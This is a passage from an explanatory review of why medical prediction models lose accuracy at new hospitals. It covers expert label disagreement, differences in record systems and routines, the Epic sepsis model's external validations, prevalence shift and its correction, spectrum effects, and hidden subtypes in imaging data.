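Suppose three raters have labelled 100 cases, and the current probabilities of disease add up to 30. The estimated prevalence is then 30/100 = 0.3. If the cases that rater 1 called diseased account for 27 of those 30, rater 1's estimated sensitivity is 27/30 = 0.9. The method calculates specificity in the same way from the probabilities of being healthy. Suppose this gives 0.95 for rater 1, and that raters 2 and 3 each have an estimated sensitivity of 0.6 and specificity of 0.8.

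Rater 1 calls a certain patient diseased and the other two call the patient healthy. Step 3 multiplies the prevalence by the probability of these three answers, first for a diseased patient and then for a healthy one:

diseased: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432

healthy: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0224

The new probability of disease is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0224), or 66%. A majority vote would have called this patient healthy.

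The method assumes that every case has one true label and that raters' errors are independent once that label is known. Neither assumption holds when hospitals label by different written rules. If three readers from hospital A and one from hospital B label the same patients, the estimated true labels will follow A's rule, and B's reader will appear to miss one diseased patient in five. The method also needs several raters to label the same cases, but most of the biopsies in PANDA's training set have only one label.

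### Training on all the labels

Developers can also keep the experts' disagreement instead of resolving it, most simply by training on the share of votes. If two out of three experts call an image positive, the target is 0.67, and the usual loss for that image is smallest when the model predicts 0.67. The output then estimates the share of experts who would call the image positive, which isn't quite the same as the probability of disease.

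When labels come from different institutions, a model can learn each institution's convention separately. Krause and colleagues had retinal grades from a screening network and from their own ophthalmologists, so they gave their model a separate output for each. For chest X-rays, Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest naming an output "NIH Pneumonia" instead of "pneumonia", so that users know whose definition it follows, and showing the results of several models side by side.

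Nichyporuk and colleagues let the network share nearly everything between the six trials. Inside the network, each layer first rescales its values to a common mean and spread, then calculates

output = scale × normalised value + shift

Each trial had its own scales and shifts, and the six trials shared all the other parameters. After training, a user can choose any trial's scales and shifts to get outlines in that trial's style.

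| Training | Average Dice score over the six trials |
| --- | --- |
| A separate network for each trial | 0.753 |
| One network on all trials, without knowing which is which | 0.739 |
| One network on all trials, with separate scales and shifts | 0.759 |

Pooling data from the trials gave the network six times as much data but made it slightly worse on average, presumably because it had no information about which outlining style to use for each scan. When it was also given the trial each scan came from, it did slightly better than without pooling. A new hospital, however, can choose a style only if it knows which existing one resembles its own.

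### Relabelling a local sample

To find out, the hospital can label some of its own patients. In the example with ten grades, B could label 100 patients at random, about 10 of whom would have grade 6. If B calls nearly all of those healthy, the threshold is too low. B could save effort by labelling only patients with grades 5 to 8, but that sample would not show how accurate the model is overall. Nichyporuk and colleagues report that a few labelled scans are enough to fit the scales and shifts for a new trial.

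More detailed labels take more time and work. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) describes a project that relabelled 546 PANDA slides gland by gland. The project took about three years and involved trained students, senior reviewers and a pathologist who made the final check. Giving each slide a single grade would be much quicker.

Cohen and colleagues oppose adapting models to local labels, because the model may just learn the hospital's biases. Their objection is strongest when the labels were made carelessly or come from unreliable reports. But if hospital B has deliberately chosen grade 7 as its cutoff because treatment does not help milder cases, the model should follow that rule. A hospital therefore needs to know why its experts label cases as they do before it uses those labels to correct a model.

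### Should disagreement be removed?

Krause and colleagues treat disagreement between graders mainly as error, and their results support this in many cases, such as when a grader overlooks a microaneurysm or mistakes a speck of dust for disease. Several of the leading teams in the PANDA competition went further and automatically removed or relabelled biopsies whose labels were far from their model's predictions. This works if the unusual labels are mistakes. But if a fifth of the labels follow a different rule, the same procedure may delete that rule from the data, and the model's agreement with the remaining labels will improve.

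A majority vote discards differences between consultants, but Sylolypavan and colleagues argue that some of these differences may be valid and clinically useful. In Bern, a classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 of 0.254. Using only the votes of consultants whose labels were easy to reproduce raised this to 0.438, better than almost all the classifiers trained on a single consultant's labels. This supports removing inconsistent labels, but not necessarily removing disagreement between consistent experts. Sylolypavan and colleagues concede that even the selective vote loses subtle differences. The comparison also favours experts who use the extremes of the scale, because only A and E could count as correct.

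Nichyporuk and colleagues argue that two hospitals can outline the same multiple sclerosis lesions differently and both be right for their purposes. The lesions fade gradually into healthy tissue, and the abnormal tissue in between has no accepted definition. A hospital that counts lesions may draw many small ones, while a hospital that measures their volume may draw fewer, larger ones.

The dispute depends largely on whether more evidence could settle a case. A second photograph would show whether a dark spot was dust on the lens, so averaging the two opinions makes little sense when somebody can take one. But where tissue has no sharp edge, another scan won't reveal one. The intensive-care grades probably fall between these cases. The consultants saw only six values and might have agreed more if they had seen the patient, but they could still have differed over how much risk to accept.

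Researchers can separate slips from stable differences by showing each expert some cases twice, as Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to do. An expert who changes a label without new information has probably made a slip. Dataset publishers can help by releasing the written rules and every expert's label. Users can then calculate a consensus from the individual labels, which they couldn't recover if only the consensus were published.

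## Hospital routines and record systems

Staff habits affect a model's inputs as well as its labels. A health record contains only what staff decided to measure and write down, and hospitals make these decisions differently. Two patients with the same illness can therefore have different records at different hospitals, even if every doctor would give them the same diagnosis.

### How the site gets into the record

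Lasko and colleagues set this out in a causal diagram. In a heart attack, for example, a clot in a narrowed artery cuts off the blood supply, part of the heart muscle dies, and the patient has chest pain while proteins from the dead cells leak into the blood. Doctors can't normally see the muscle die, so they infer it from observations such as a troponin result, and somebody has to decide to make each observation.

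| Part of the diagram | Heart attack | How the site can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes | Narrowed artery, clot | Local diet, exercise, medicines |
| The disease itself | Death of heart muscle | Through the causes |
| Effects | Chest pain, proteins in the blood | Through the disease |
| Decisions to observe | Whether and when to test troponin | Ordering habits, the team on duty |
| Observations | Troponin result, notes, billing code | Instruments, staff, payment rules |

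A model estimates P(Y|O), the probability of the label given the observations. The site directly influences these observations, so the model can learn the site's practices along with the signs of disease. Lasko and colleagues argue that a model given the true causes C and effects E could estimate P(Y|C, E) instead, and knowing the site would then add no information. But hospitals don't record C and E directly.

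Missing data are informative because doctors decide which patients to test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients at hospital A have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order a lactate test, which helps them judge how ill a patient is, for 40 of these 50 patients and for 60 of the other 950. Sepsis is then present in 40 of the 100 tested patients, compared with 10 of the 900 untested patients.

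Hospital B has patients identical to Hospital A's but includes lactate in its standard admission tests. A model that had learned only from test orders at Hospital A would give every patient at Hospital B a 40% risk, predicting 400 cases when there are 50. Finlayson and colleagues warn that standard sets of orders can inflate risk scores in this way.

### The hour of a blood test

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 laboratory tests at two large Boston hospitals to find out how much information real orders carry. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen between July 2005 and July 2006. For each kind of test, they picked one of a patient's measurements at random and predicted whether the records would show the patient alive three years after that period ended.

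All the models included age, sex and race. Some added the test result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as abnormal. Others added the hour and weekday of the order and, if the patient had taken the same test before, the time between the two tests.

Whether a patient had a test, whatever the result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

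Agniel and colleagues could compare the timing of tests with their results for 210 tests that patients had often taken at least twice. For 174 of them, timing, results or both improved on predictions of survival from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those 174 tests (68%). Finlayson and colleagues give 86% for this comparison, but that figure refers to the presence of a test order.

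The white blood cell count, which can rise in an infection, gives some striking contrasts:

| When doctors ordered the count | Result | Alive three years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last count | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last count | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last count | High | 95.3% |

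Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient, and most people tested at that hour are already in hospital. The clinical setting explained part, but not all, of the association with the hour of testing. Some blood values also vary over the day for biological reasons.

Despite the 68% figure, test results could still add a lot to a full clinical model. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used crude models that looked at one kind of test at a time, whereas a doctor reads a result alongside everything else about the patient. They did not try their models at other hospitals, but they warn that a model built on the timing of tests might be useful only at the two hospitals where they worked. At a hospital that takes routine blood samples from all its inpatients at 4 am, the hour of a test would be a much weaker sign of how ill someone is.

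### New software and new codes

A hospital's record system can also change suddenly while its patients stay much the same. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care software, CareVue, with MetaVision. Heart rate changed from item 211 in the database to item 220045, and every other measurement also got a new number.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how changes in hospital records over time affect models that predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data. They used 21,877 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of one hospital's records from 2001 to 2012. The public version hides the dates, but the researchers had permission to use the true years. For each year from 2003 on, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

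The researchers also tried a fix in which clinical experts sorted the 181 database items into 68 groups by meaning and converted them to common units, so that the old and new heart-rate items became one variable. The table gives the largest fall in AUC from the first test year to any later year.

| Model | Original items | Grouped items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
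| Neural network for sequences (LSTM) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Neural network designed for missing values (GRU-D) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the original items, a model trained before 2008 receives no pulse readings after the software switch, because item 211 is empty. Patients and treatments also changed over the decade, but the software was probably the main cause of the drop in performance, since performance fell sharply at the switch and grouping the items prevented most of the loss.

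The usual test, which splits patients at random, would have hidden much of this. When Nestor and colleagues tested the random forest that way, with all the years mixed together, it had an AUC of 0.82 on the original items. When they tested it on future years, its AUC averaged 0.76.

Lasko and colleagues describe a subtler fault than a missing pulse, which somebody would probably notice. Two hospitals can both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, and still give equivalent tests different codes. Results can also come in different units, sometimes labelled with the wrong unit.

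When a hospital switches diagnosis coding systems, for example from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a model that uses codes as inputs receives a different history for the same patient. If the codes serve as labels, the model's measured accuracy can fall even though its predictions are as good as before.

Payment rules can have larger effects. Finlayson and colleagues cite work by Gohil and colleagues (2016) on what happened after the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Almost immediately, recorded cases of non-severe sepsis doubled, those of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, and those of sepsis present on admission rose 3.8-fold. Recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell at the same time.

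The likely explanation is that hospitals began to code milder cases. If 30 of 100 coded patients die, and the hospital then starts coding another 100 patients with milder illness, 10 of whom die, mortality among coded patients falls from 30% to 20% without any change in care. A model trained on records from before the change would overestimate the risk of death for patients coded after it.

Hospitals leave many sepsis cases uncoded, and whether a case gets a billing code depends partly on the doctor's choice of words. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* (2025) reports correct codes for only 30.7% of severe sepsis cases. If no doctor had written "sepsis" in the chart, the probability of a sepsis code was 5.5%.

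### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a record-based model involves several of these problems at once. Epic, whose record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model updated a risk score every 15 minutes based on routine data, including antibiotic orders.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). That review's pooled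 estimate from outside studies is 0.65.

Wong, Otles and colleagues used an alert threshold of 6. At that score, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The alerts might have improved care in just 183 cases, in which the patient had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. That is about one case for every 38 stays with an alert.

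Epic replied that the threshold was low and so would be expected to produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. A low threshold doesn't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more patients.

A better defence is that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria, partly in combination with diagnosis codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the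 drop in performance to Michigan's more careful definition.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show that the definition of sepsis can greatly affect a model's measured performance. They ran the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three definitions.

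| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients, hospitals and model were the same, so the definition alone changed the AUC by 0.09. The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's was 0.13 to 0.20. Dutta and colleagues also cite Cull and colleagues' study of the first version, which used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, in line with Epic's results. But that study was at a different hospital, so other differences could have contributed.

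Timing can matter even more than the definition. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the tool's first version ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than chance, when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

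The researchers suspect that the model was relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they think a patient may have sepsis, so a model that uses these orders looks accurate in cases where its predictions add little to what the doctors already think. Its accuracy would also depend on how quickly each hospital's doctors act. The published figures don't show how much timing, the definition and real differences between hospitals each contributed to the original gap.

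### The alerts during Covid-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to the pandemic, which changed the mix of patients and therefore the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

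Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. From the third week before that case to the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

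Cancelled operations explain part of that rise, because they removed relatively healthy people from the patient count. If none of the missing patients would have had alerts, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from patients with higher scores. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is less clear whether those alerts were wrong. Over a quarter of hospitalised Covid-19 patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for people who were dangerously ill, though not with the bacterial sepsis that the hospitals' procedures were designed for.

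### The second version

The second version uses gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). Hospitals can train it on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition at each.

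| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

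The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and some of this variation probably comes from differences between patients, since sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that people arrive with.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour until a blood count is available. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can take and process one, so a faster laboratory would make the same model more useful. Because of this advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of cases catches only about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

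The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues used only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues likewise found little or no drop when they used only predictions from before antibiotics or cultures. But when they used only those from before the first lactate order, their AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure that reflects how many flagged patients have sepsis also improved, so this restriction may have changed which patients they were comparing.

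All four health systems had tuned the model to their own data, so the study can't show how well an untuned copy would transfer. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

### Pneumonia and asthma

Treatment changes outcomes, so it also changes what a model learns from them. In 1997, researchers modeled the risk of death from pneumonia to identify patients who could safely stay at home. In 2015, another team used a more interpretable method and found that patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk than others. These patients had died less often because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care.

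Invented figures show the problem:

| | Deaths with usual hospital care | Deaths if sent home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia with asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Pneumonia without asthma | 10% | 15% |

A model trained on hospital patients can learn only the first column, so a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would first discharge the patients who most need to stay.

Lasko and colleagues argue that the model estimated the risk under usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know the risk without that care. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two would be similar for low-risk patients. The 2015 team corrected the weight for asthma by hand, along with others that looked odd, and later authors cited the case as an unintended consequence of machine learning. Lasko and colleagues think both groups overlooked the false assumption. Correcting weights by hand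 also fixes only the errors that someone notices.

Their argument is convincing for the decision to send patients home, and pooling data from more hospitals wouldn't solve that problem if they all treated asthma the same way. But the model could also fail at its original task of predicting risk under usual care. At a hospital that puts pneumonia patients with asthma on an ordinary ward, their risk would be higher than the model predicts. Changes in care over time can cause similar errors. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of cardiovascular risk in England, where predictions became miscalibrated, probably because more people were taking statins.

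### Common formats and clinical definitions

Hospitals can prevent some of these failures by translating their records into a common data format, such as the OHDSI common data model, which gives institutions a shared structure for defining groups of patients. Somebody still has to map each local item to the right standard one. The item groups that worked for Nestor and colleagues were specific to one database, and another record system would need new ones. An automatic method that matched item descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped two of their four models somewhat, but the other two still failed.

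Even a perfect conversion of records to a common format doesn't remove differences in hospital routines. If hospital A tests lactate only when clinicians suspect a problem and hospital B tests everyone, the format gives both tests the same name, but a model trained at A still gives too much weight to the fact that a test was ordered at B.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend basing labels on clinical definitions that don't depend on billing. This protects a model from changes in payment rules, but not from differences in care. For example, when Wong, Currey and colleagues applied the Sepsis-3 definition, they required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection. Under these criteria, a patient whom nobody treats for infection can't count as a case, and a hospital whose doctors order more cultures may record more sepsis than another hospital with identical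 patients.

Developers could also remove every input that reflects local routines. Lasko and colleagues expect this to ruin performance, because nearly everything in a record depends on those routines to some degree. Agniel and colleagues likewise regard the timing of orders as useful information that models should represent explicitly.

Lasko and colleagues propose splitting the model in two. A process model, trained separately for each site, would estimate the patient's actual condition from the local records. A disease model, shared by all sites, would then make the prediction from that estimate. They cite a similar eye-scan system by De Fauw and colleagues, which first outlines the tissue and then recommends whether to refer the patient. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on a new type. Retraining only the first stage reduced the error rate on the new type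 to 3%.

That worked because people could label the layers of the retina by hand. The hidden causes and effects behind an ordinary health record are harder to label, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal.

### Foundation models trained on records

Foundation models for health records process a patient's history as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes text. During training, the model predicts hidden or future events, such as the next diagnosis, laboratory value or prescription. Many of these events are decisions by staff, so a model that correctly predicts an antibiotic after a blood culture has learned about the training hospital's treatment practices as well as about infections.

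Doctors leave out tests they consider unnecessary, and some diagnoses enter the record only when billing requires them. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, warns that training on raw records can build such biases into the model, and every application built on it then inherits them. More data from the same hospitals doesn't obviously help, since it reflects the same habits.

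It is less clear how much performance these models lose at a new hospital. Zheng considers their behaviour on new groups of patients poorly understood, and cites a review of 84 clinical foundation models which concluded that most evaluations used tasks that reveal little about a model's value to a health system. Zheng's warning is based on how the data arise and doesn't establish how large the loss would be. To test it, researchers would need to run the same model at hospitals with different ordering habits, before and after mapping their codes, to separate a drop caused by unfamiliar codes from one caused by unfamiliar routines.

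## Real differences between patient populations

Two hospitals with the same scanners, labelling rules and routines would still see different patients. The simplest difference is how common a disease is. If it is rare at the new site, that alone can make most of a model's alarms false.

### How common the disease is

Consider a model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, used on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

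| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Sick patients the model flags | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 980 |
| Healthy patients the model flags | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule:

share of positives that are right = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

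The model misses the same share of sick patients and falsely flags the same share of healthy patients at both hospitals. But the second hospital has 49 healthy patients for every sick one, so false alarms there outnumber correct ones by more than five to one.

Even a very specific model has this problem when a disease is rare. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a model that detects air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Its specificity is 97%, but at a prevalence of 1%, only 12.5% of its alarms would be correct. The developers found this acceptable because the model is meant to move urgent X-rays up the queue, and a radiologist would review only about eight flagged X-rays for each real case.

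If the prevalence changes and nothing else does, a hospital can correct the predicted probabilities with one multiplication. It first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and then calculates

new odds = old odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

In the example, a patient with a positive result at the first hospital has a 0.69 probability of disease, or odds of 180/80 = 2.25. The overall odds of disease fall from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. The new odds after a positive result are therefore 2.25 × 0.0204 / 0.25 = 0.184. This is a probability of 0.184 / 1.184, or about 0.16, which matches the count in the table. In a logistic regression, this correction only requires adding a constant to the intercept, which is why Lasko and colleagues call differences in prevalence easy to accommodate in simple linear models.

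Correcting for a change in prevalence multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. This doesn't change the patients' ranking or the AUC, so it can't reverse a drop in AUC like the arthritis model's. A change in prevalence alone doesn't change the AUC either, so it can't explain such a drop.

### Estimating prevalence without local labels

A new hospital often doesn't know how common the disease is among its patients. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a method that needs only the model's outputs there. The share of patients the model flags is

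flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The developers know the sensitivity and specificity from their own test data, and the hospital can count the flagged patients, so they can solve for the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

At the second hospital, the model flags 116 of 1,000 patients. The estimated prevalence is (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02, which is correct. With more than two diagnoses, a confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. This table shows how often the model gives each answer for each true diagnosis, and solving for the prevalences means inverting it. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its error rates for each diagnosis are the same at both hospitals.

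Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true prevalences as the data grow, but estimating the prevalence of a rare disease takes a lot of data. With 1,000 patients, chance moves the flagged share by about 2 percentage points either way, so the 95% interval for the estimate runs from about zero to 4.5%. With 10,000 patients, the interval narrows to 1.2% to 2.8%.

The method assumes that each disease looks the same at both sites, that every diagnosis at the new site occurs in the training data, and that the model can tell the diagnoses apart. Only the last assumption is easy to check in advance. If a different scanner lowers the specificity from 90% to 85%, the model flags 16.5% of the patients at the second hospital, and the formula gives a prevalence of 8% instead of 2%.

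The method can also fail when sites use different sets of labels. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a group of patients labelled under a standard that did not include one of the subtypes. The estimation and detection procedures tested there did not reveal the omission, so developers would have had to learn of it from the documentation.

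The main alternative is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps, much like Dawid and Skene's method. It corrects each patient's probability using the current prevalence estimate, then averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a newer method that consistently beat it, but the tests used pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, not medical data.

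Godau and colleagues studied 30 medical image classification tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) and the extended *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025). They found that ignoring prevalence can seriously damage a model's calibration, its decision threshold and the assessment of its performance. The effect on assessment is easy to overlook. In the example with two hospitals, the F1 falls from 0.78 to 0.26, although the model's ability to recognise sick and healthy patients is the same at both. Godau and colleagues also found that they could estimate prevalence reliably from the data, and they propose using the estimate to adjust a model without new labels.

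Differences in prevalence probably aren't the main problem in most large failures, though. Gustafsson and Rantalainen trained models on prostate biopsies from Radboud with a skewed mix of cancer grades and tested them on Radboud biopsies skewed the other way. Agreement with the reference grades fell only a little. When they balanced the grades in both hospitals' data and tested Radboud-trained models on Karolinska biopsies, agreement still fell by a large amount.

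### Mild cases and look-alikes

A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on which people with and without the disease take it, although medical textbooks often treat them as fixed and the odds correction assumes they are. For example, a model might catch 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, and wrongly flag 40% of people with a similar-looking condition and 5% of other people without the disease.

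| | Specialist hospital | Community clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe cases among the sick | 80% | 20% |
| Look-alikes among those without the disease | 30% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 67% |
| Specificity | 84.5% | 93% |

The model gives the same results for the same kind of patient in both places. Its sensitivity is lower at the clinic because more of the patients with the disease have mild cases, and its specificity is higher because fewer of the patients without the disease have a condition that resembles it.

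This also makes the estimate of prevalence wrong. If 2% of the clinic's patients have the disease, the model flags about 8% of all patients there. With the specialist hospital's sensitivity and specificity, the formula then gives a prevalence of −10%. Because a negative prevalence is impossible, the clinic can tell that something other than prevalence has changed, which it could not tell from an estimate that was wrong but plausible.

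Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use measurement error to explain the effect. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7 mmol/L for diabetes. A small measurement error can misclassify a person whose true value is 7.1, but rarely one whose true value is 12. The number of misclassifications therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. In their simulations, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% as the population's average value changed.

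The way researchers recruit patients can have the same effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, who mostly have nothing resembling a throat infection, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another study tests ordinary people and reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures and a 50% chance using the second's. Both calculations use the same 10% prevalence, so the whole difference comes from the mix of people in the studies.

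It is less certain how often the effect matters in real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. The resulting difference is small between two similar hospitals but large between a specialist hospital and a screening programme.

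Castro and colleagues would call a difference between sites in the share of severe cases a manifestation shift, which is hard to correct. However, if the developers label mild and severe cases separately, the shift becomes a change in the prevalence of two known subtypes. They can then estimate and correct it like any other change in prevalence, provided the model can distinguish the two subtypes.

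### Subtypes hidden in a good average

Developers can't allow for subtypes they haven't labelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) looked for such subtypes in three collections of X-rays.

Their most worrying example is again pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A radiologist noticed that there was no drain in many of the cases that a well-known type of model had missed. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

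| | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax with a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Pneumothorax without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All pneumothorax cases | 0.87 | |

Drains were visible in 80% of the cases, so the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The untreated patients are the ones who could die if nobody notices their condition. An emergency department that bought the model because of its overall AUC would get an AUC closer to 0.77.

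(The figures don't quite fit together. If both groups had been compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC would be their weighted average, which is 0.91.)

The hip-fracture model in the same study was much better, with an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%. But it caught only 90% of subtle fractures, which made up 38 of the 643 cases. At a hospital where 30% of fractures were subtle, the same model would miss about 4% of all fractures instead of 2%, only because the mix of fractures was different.

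Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden subtypes. Experts can list and label subtypes in advance, which works only for those they think of. Experts can also study the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, which is quicker but depends on what they notice. Finally, an algorithm can group similar cases by their embeddings and look for groups with many errors. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 84% of cases in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. It separated almost nothing useful on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands.

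Methods that train a model to improve on the group where it performs worst usually require data on which group each patient belongs to. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) therefore presents CAPRA, a method for finding relevant subgroups when the records needed to define them are missing or incomplete.

Lasko and colleagues point out that a model's performance can also improve at a new site if more of the cases there are easy. Somebody could even inflate a test result deliberately, they note, by adding healthy people who are easy to tell apart from the patients.

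### Age, ancestry and other illnesses

Physical differences between patients can change what a measurement means. Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so a tumour of the same size is harder to see in younger women, who tend to have denser breasts. A model trained mostly on women over 60 will have been trained on few of these difficult images.

Other illnesses can produce false alarms. B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose heart failure, can also be high in people with kidney failure or high blood pressure in the lungs. A hospital with a large kidney unit will have many such patients. Test performance can also vary with a patient's blood pressure. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic pressure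 of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in those with a higher pressure. For someone with a 20% risk before the test, a positive result would raise the risk to 81% in the first group and 49% in the second.

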